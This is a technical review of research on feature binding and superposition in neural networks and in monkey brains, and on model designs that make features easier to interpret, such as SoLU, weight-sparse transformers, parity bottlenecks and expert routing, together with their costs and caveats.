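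Huang and colleagues tested DINOv2-Large, a vision transformer that produces a vector for each patch of an image and one summary vector for the whole image. Each test image contained 18 of 64 possible coloured shapes. Identifying them takes 39.9 bits, and knowing exactly which colours and which shapes appear provides only 7 of those bits. A perfect factored code for the whole scene would therefore leave 32.9 bits unknown.

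| Representation | Probe | Share of binding information | Share beyond what the features reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary vector | Linear | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Summary vector | Quadratic | 44.9% | 37.9% |
| Summary vector | Deep network | 48.5% | 42.4% |
| All patch vectors | Attention, then quadratic | 92.2% | 94.1% |

The summary vector contains some information about pairings, but a linear readout recovers almost none of it. The quadratic probe, which multiplies pairs of activations, worked nearly as well when each object's score had to be the product of a term that depended only on colour and one that depended only on shape, much as in a tensor product. A researcher who used only linear probes would conclude that the summary was just a sum of features.

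The patch vectors do better largely because they act as slots. The objects in these images never overlapped, and the attention probe nearly always attended to the patch containing the object in question. Crowding makes binding harder. In a test of the summary vector and the average of the patch vectors on 3D objects, the share beyond the features fell from 58.7% to 45.0% as the objects hid more of one another. These figures measure what a probe can decode, and Huang and colleagues note that the model may not use all of it.

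### Partly shared subspaces in the brain

Recordings from monkeys show a code intermediate between a shared direction and separate slots. In *Semi-orthogonal subspaces for value mediate a tradeoff between binding and generalization*, Johnston, Fine and colleagues (2023) analysed 929 neurons in five brain regions that respond to reward. Six macaques chose between two gambles, one shown on the left of a screen and one on the right. To choose well, a monkey has to bind each gamble's value to its side.

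Suppose the activity is avₗ + bvᵣ, where a and b are the values of the left and right gambles, and vₗ and vᵣ are unit vectors. If the vectors are the same, the activity depends only on a + b, so swapping the gambles doesn't change it. If they are at right angles, the two values are easy to separate, but a readout trained on the left gamble won't work for the right one. The table shows the results for angles in between, with one gamble worth 1 and the other worth 0.

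| Angle between the directions | Change in activity when the gambles trade places | Share of the value that a readout trained on the other side picks up |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 100% |
| 30° | 0.52 | 87% |
| 60° | 1.00 | 50% |
| 90° | 1.41 | 0% |

Noise can hide a small change, so a smaller angle makes binding errors more likely. Stronger activity reduces both kinds of error, so the trade-off applies only when signal strength is limited.

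In all five regions, the directions for left and right value were less alike than noise alone would explain. In every region except the posterior cingulate cortex, they were also more alike than unrelated directions would be. A classifier trained on the values of left gambles predicted the values of right gambles better than chance in every region. The ventral striatum had the most general code and no significant sign of binding, while the posterior cingulate cortex favoured binding. The other three regions were in between.

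Johnston and colleagues calculated the rates of binding errors from the geometry instead of observing them. They did find a link with behaviour. In two of the three regions tested, the neural signal for which side was better was weaker when the monkey chose the worse gamble. The signal for whether the earlier or later gamble was better did not differ significantly on those trials, which suggests that the monkeys weren't simply paying less attention. But the analysis covered only 12 recording sessions, and only two came from the posterior cingulate cortex, where the effect was clearest.

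### Attention over tensor products

Civelekoğlu and Prémont-Schwarz (2026), in *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization*, built role-filler binding into an attention layer. Each object is a sum of bindings such as

O = colour ⊗ yellow + shape ⊗ triangle.

Adding these objects together would lose the pairings, as shown above, so the layer first multiplies each object by itself:

M = O₁ ⊗ O₁ + O₂ ⊗ O₂ + …

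The product includes a term that joins yellow to triangle. To find the shape of the yellow object, the layer compares each stored object's colour with yellow and adds up the objects, weighted by how closely they match. If the colour vectors are at right angles to each other, only yellow objects contribute to the sum. The layer then reads out their shape, transforms it and binds it to a new role.

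This memory is large. With five roles and ten-dimensional fillers, each object takes 50 numbers and the memory takes 2,500. It also stores only pairs of features, which isn't always enough to identify objects with three. For example, a small red circle, a small blue square, a large red square and a large blue circle together produce exactly the same memory as the other four combinations of those sizes, colours and shapes.

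Civelekoğlu and Prémont-Schwarz tested the layer on a task in which it receives two objects and must replace one property of the first with the corresponding property of the second. They left certain combinations, such as red squares, out of the training data. On red squares, the new layer had a lower error than an ordinary attention layer or a residual network, whether the unseen combination appeared in an input or only in the output. It kept this advantage when the researchers made the factors interact by adding a component that mixed shape and colour.

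The comparison covers only single layers, so the advantage might shrink in deeper networks. The researchers also supplied the factors by hand, and the layer produced another list of factors, so it never had to extract factors from an image or generate an image of the result. Networks with disentangled codes failed at those two steps on unseen combinations of factors.

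## Building networks with less superposition

Researchers can also try to prevent superposition, or at least make the features easier to find, by designing the network differently. Barez and colleagues group several such designs by whether they make the features, the weights or the attention sparse. A readable network usually predicts less accurately than an ordinary one, needs more neurons or costs more to train. (Adversarial training sometimes reduces overlap too, but its purpose is robustness.)

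### An activation function that favours single neurons

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the activation function in a transformer's MLP blocks with one they called SoLU:

SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

The neurons' fractions sum to 1, and the neurons with the largest inputs get most of that total. If four neurons receive (4, 0, 0, 0), the first outputs about 3.8. If they receive (2, 2, 2, 2), a vector of the same length, each outputs only 0.5, so the length falls from 4 to 1. A feature therefore keeps more of its length when it is on one neuron than when it is spread over several.

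On its own, SoLU made transformers perform like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller. When the team added layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard size, models of up to 50 billion parameters performed about as well as ordinary models of the same size. But normalisation can enlarge a spread-out pattern that SoLU has shrunk. Elhage and colleagues suspect that some features stay superposed in small activations, where they are harder to find than before.

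Some of the authors judged interpretability by spending a minute or two on each neuron, looking at the text that activated it most, without knowing which model it came from. They counted a neuron as interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models of up to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to about 60%. In the 64-layer model, the share rose only from 33% to 42%, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 60 neurons tested from each version.

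The team later became more pessimistic about this test because it ignores weak activations. SoLU encourages strong activations to have a single meaning, so a neuron could pass while its weak activations carry several other features. The essay *Interpretability isn't free* suggests that these hidden features may mean the core of the problem can't be solved. A simpler explanation is that the SoLU models had no more neurons than the ordinary ones. If a layer has more features than neurons, changing the activation function can't give each feature its own neuron.

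### One feature per neuron in a toy model

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, varied the number of neurons separately. They used a random matrix to compress 512 features, about eight of them active at a time, into 64 dimensions, then used a layer of 1,024 ReLU neurons to help recover the original features. They presented the features one at a time and called a neuron monosemantic if a single feature accounted for more than 99.9% of its total response.

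Networks trained with different learning rates reached the same loss but had very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. They had converged to different local minima, solutions that no small change to the weights can improve. In the network with the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features had one monosemantic neuron each, and five had two.

The monosemantic neurons had negative biases, so weak interference from other features did not activate them. Jermyn and colleagues therefore started training with all biases near −1. No neurons responded at first, so there was no gradient to learn from. The researchers gradually shrank the biases towards zero until neurons began to respond, and stopped shrinking them for the second half of training. The resulting networks were highly monosemantic at every learning rate, with no increase in loss.

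Reducing superposition this way required a wide layer, with 16 times as many neurons as input dimensions. With 256 to 512 neurons, the negative biases made the loss slightly worse. Jermyn and colleagues tried to reduce the compute the wide layer needed by leaving out connections at random, but this raised the loss so much that a fully connected layer did better for the same compute.

The method also needs sparse features. Monosemantic neurons became less common once about 16 features were active at a time, and almost none remained at 128. Even the best networks kept about 65 polysemantic neurons, one more than the number of input dimensions. These neurons mainly adjusted how confident the output was.

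The researchers knew the true features, so this result did not depend on human judgement. But the 64-dimensional input still held 512 overlapping features, and only the wide layer separated them. A transformer's residual stream is like that narrow input, so it could stay superposed even if every MLP neuron had a single meaning.

### Transformers with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, reduced the number of connections instead. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the share they kept over the first half of training, to about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models. A weight set to zero could become nonzero again if a later update made it large enough. They also set about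 three-quarters of the activations to zero at each point where a component reads or writes.

When a network has few connections, spreading a feature out uses up many of them. A neuron needs one weight to write a feature to a single channel (coordinate) of the residual stream, and a later neuron needs another to read it. If the feature is spread over 50 channels, each neuron needs 50 weights, which the network can't use for anything else.

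To measure interpretability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two next tokens, such as a single or double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could perform it. They gave every neuron and channel an on-off switch, then trained the switches to keep the task loss low while leaving as few on as possible. They fixed each switched-off component at its average activation over the training data. The target loss was 0.15, which a model would get by always giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

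At the same training loss, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models. These circuits were also causally important. A sparse model could still do the task with everything outside the circuit frozen, but did much worse when the researchers removed only the circuit.

The factor of 16 reflects more than superposition. Gao and colleagues mainly measured a circuit's size by its number of nonzero weights. If ten channels connect to ten neurons, a dense circuit has 100 of these, while a sparse one may have only a few. A dense model would also need large circuits if its features were orthogonal but lay in directions that don't line up with its neurons and channels, because the search can switch off only whole neurons and channels. Still, smaller circuits give a person fewer connections to check, whatever the reason for their size.

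### What the circuits do

The researchers chose three circuits that looked simple and worked them out by hand, spending about a day on each. The circuit that closes strings uses nine connections. One early neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and the second's to copy its type. These components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so it might be possible to find such a circuit without a specific task in mind.

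Another circuit chooses between one closing bracket, for a flat list, and two, for a list nested inside another. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, and a second attention head compares the average with a threshold. The average falls as the text gets longer, so the circuit should mistake long nested lists for flat ones. Two opening brackets in ten tokens give an average of 0.2, but in 40 tokens they give only 0.05, less than a single bracket in ten tokens. As predicted, the complete model often failed to close long nested lists correctly. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment also made it close a flat list as if it were nested. A successful prediction about new inputs is better evidence for an explanation than a plausible label, because the prediction could have been wrong.

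*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, which isn't true of dense models.

Some superposition remains. In harder tasks, a concept is often spread over several components that also do other things, though less than in dense models. The circuits also fall short of a stricter test than fixing a component at its average. In this test, replacing an activation with any other that supposedly has the same meaning should make no difference.

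### Capability, readability and compute

For a model of fixed size, fewer nonzero weights mean smaller circuits but a higher loss. Gao and colleagues reduced both the loss and the size of the circuits by widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same. Doubling the width this way gives each neuron half as many connections on average, but there are four times as many places where a weight could go, and the network can store information in which places are used. Gao and colleagues haven't managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

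These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Much of this difference comes from hardware. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the units that multiply dense blocks of numbers perform about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. The fast units can't process scattered nonzero weights efficiently. Better software would help, but Gao and colleagues think these models will never be as efficient as dense ones.

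### Parity bottlenecks

In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) leave the weights dense and restrict the input to each MLP block. Before every block, a bottleneck rewrites the incoming vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, much as an SAE does. Unlike with an SAE, the block receives only this sum, so the network has to learn to work with it.

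Learning a dictionary for every layer would increase a model from 1.3 billion parameters to 4.5 billion and make training about three times slower per token. Mack and colleagues avoid this by computing most directions from the features' index numbers. Each of a direction's d coordinates is +1/√d if certain bits of the index contain an even number of ones, and −1/√d if they contain an odd number. For example, in the index 101, a coordinate based on the first and third bits is positive because they contain two ones, while a coordinate based on the first and second bits is negative because they contain one. With a suitable choice of bits, no two directions have a dot product above about 0.045 in 2,048 dimensions.

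The bottleneck also selects features in two steps to avoid checking every one. It first selects 16 of the vector's 2,048 coordinates, which serve as the first level of features. The second level has 32,768 features, but the bottleneck scores only those linked to the 16 and selects 32 of them.

This design still uses superposition, packing nearly 35,000 features into 2,048 dimensions. If 48 features are active at equal strength, the typical interference in the readout of a second-level feature would be about 0.15. The design does provide a list of the directions and of the active features. SAEs with frozen random directions reconstructed an ordinary model's activations poorly, but here the network trains with the directions already fixed.

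The 1.3-billion-parameter bottleneck model reached a loss of 2.808 after 20 billion tokens. A dense model of the same size reached 2.828 after three billion, so the bottleneck model used 6.7 times as much data to reach a similar loss. Each token also took about 1.2 times as long, so training required about eight times as much computing time. Mack and colleagues estimate a range of 8 to 14 times for models of this size.

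### How readable the bottleneck features are

Mack and colleagues compared the bottleneck features with SAEs trained on dense models by counting how many features they had to edit to change an answer, such as from "he" to "she". The bottleneck needed fewer edits on all three tasks. However, one edit to the bottleneck could swap one feature for another, while an SAE needed one edit to remove the old feature and another to add the new one. Because the test set limits of one, two and four edits, this could account for a good part of the difference.

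The bottleneck features were also better for detecting concepts and showed almost no absorption. Absorption may be low partly because a fixed dictionary can't learn a direction that merges two others. The bottleneck did worse than both kinds of SAE on automated explanation, where a language model describes each feature and tests the description.

In the steering tests, another language model rated how strongly the text shifted towards a concept, from 0 to 2. The best average was about 0.23 for the bottleneck and 0.18 for the SAE, and the bottleneck's text stayed more fluent. But Mack and colleagues steered the bottleneck model at many layers and the dense model at only one, because each worked best that way. Most of these tests also used a version trained with extra objectives, which had a loss of 2.842, so the 8-fold estimate applies to a slightly different model.

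The bottleneck guarantees that an MLP block uses only features on the list, but not that each feature has one meaning. The researchers found that positive and negative values of the same feature usually stood for unrelated concepts, and they count these as two features. Attention still reads the ordinary residual stream, where the guarantee doesn't apply.

### Expert routing

Many large language models already use a kind of sparsity called mixture of experts. A layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. If two experts are never active together, features in one can't interfere with features in the other within those experts.

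Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, added routing to the toy model of superposition. They divided 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts and compared the results with an ordinary 20-dimensional layer. The ordinary layer had the most features per dimension, and this number fell as the number of experts rose. But here too, the networks with less superposition had a higher loss than the ordinary layer at every level of sparsity.

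The trend across numbers of experts is uncertain because of how Chaudhari and colleagues define the score. They average over experts using routing weights, then divide by the number of active experts, which was one, two and five in the three networks. If the weights already add up to 1, as their description suggests, this division alone would lower the score as the number of active experts increased.

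They also describe an ideal network with no superposition, which has a separate expert for every possible set of active features. With 100 features and three active at a time, it would need 161,700 experts. The choice of expert is a joint code, so the network avoids interference, but the number of experts grows as quickly as the size of any other joint code.

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) looked for the same effect in 12 real language models. They trained probes to detect 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and types of code, from only a few neurons. A single neuron was often enough in the mixture-of-experts models but much less often in dense ones. The probes worked better on models that used a smaller share of their experts for each token. They also worked better on OLMoE, which uses one billion of its seven billion parameters for each token, than on a dense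 model that uses all seven billion.

The comparison favours the experts in two ways. The probes used only tokens that the router had already sent to the expert, so the router had done part of the sorting. Herbst and colleagues also took the best result from any expert in any layer, which gives a model with many experts more chances to contain a good neuron. Separately, a probe that succeeds with one neuron shows that the neuron responds to the concept, but the neuron may also respond to other concepts.

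Herbst and colleagues then had a language model describe whole experts. Another model could usually use these descriptions to tell which texts activated the expert, with scores mostly above 0.8 out of 1. One expert closed brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and another responded to the administrative geography of Iran. New prompts based on the descriptions usually activated the right expert, and its output contributed strongly to the expected word. However, the researchers didn't remove experts to see whether the prediction changed.

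### Comparing the prices

| Design | Price | Test of interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| SoLU with normalisation | Almost no change in loss, but some features may be harder to find | Human judgement |
| Negative starting biases | 16 times as many neurons as input dimensions | Known features in a toy model |
| Weight-sparse transformers | 100–1,000 times the compute | Causal intervention, with three circuits read by hand |
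| Parity bottlenecks | 8–14 times the training cost | Causal intervention, automated explanation and probes |
| Expert routing | Higher loss in toy models, no added cost where models already use it | Probes, automated explanation and attribution |

Weight-sparse transformers need the most compute, but the extra compute may be justified because researchers have traced complete circuits in them down to single weights. Nobody has done this with the parity model or with expert routing. The models also differ greatly in size and training data, so a fair comparison would train each design to the same loss on the same data and apply the same causal tests.

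### Whether a sparse model explains a dense one

Weight-sparse models take too much compute to replace the dense models that people use, and what researchers learn from sparse models may not apply to dense ones. Jermyn and colleagues trained toy networks that had the same loss but very different neurons, so similar performance doesn't imply similar mechanisms. A sparse model might even be readable because it solves the task in a way that a dense model wouldn't.

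Gao and colleagues have some evidence that sparse and dense models are alike. The two tend to predict the same tokens poorly, about as consistently as two dense models with different random seeds. Dense models of similar ability also made errors on long lists, as one would expect from the sparse circuit. A shared mechanism would explain these errors, but a different mechanism could produce them too.

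A more direct approach is to train a sparse model together with a particular dense model. Small networks called bridges translate between the two models' activations before every attention and MLP block. During training, a computation can start in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other, and the result should match the dense model's prediction. This pushes the sparse model to represent what the dense model represents at the same depth.

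In the first test, the researchers changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon. Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary, and both tests used a hand-picked channel in a four-layer model.

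The tests show that a direction found in the sparse model can control the dense one, but SAE directions can do that too. To show that the models share a circuit, researchers would have to translate several steps of the circuit into the dense model and check that changing an early step there alters the later ones as the sparse circuit predicts.

Training a sparse model takes a lot of compute even with bridges, so Gao and colleagues suggest training one on a narrow set of important cases, such as deception or refusal. This would take less compute than explaining everything a model does, but the explanation might fail on inputs outside the set. Expert routing needs no bridge, because researchers can study the experts in the model people use.
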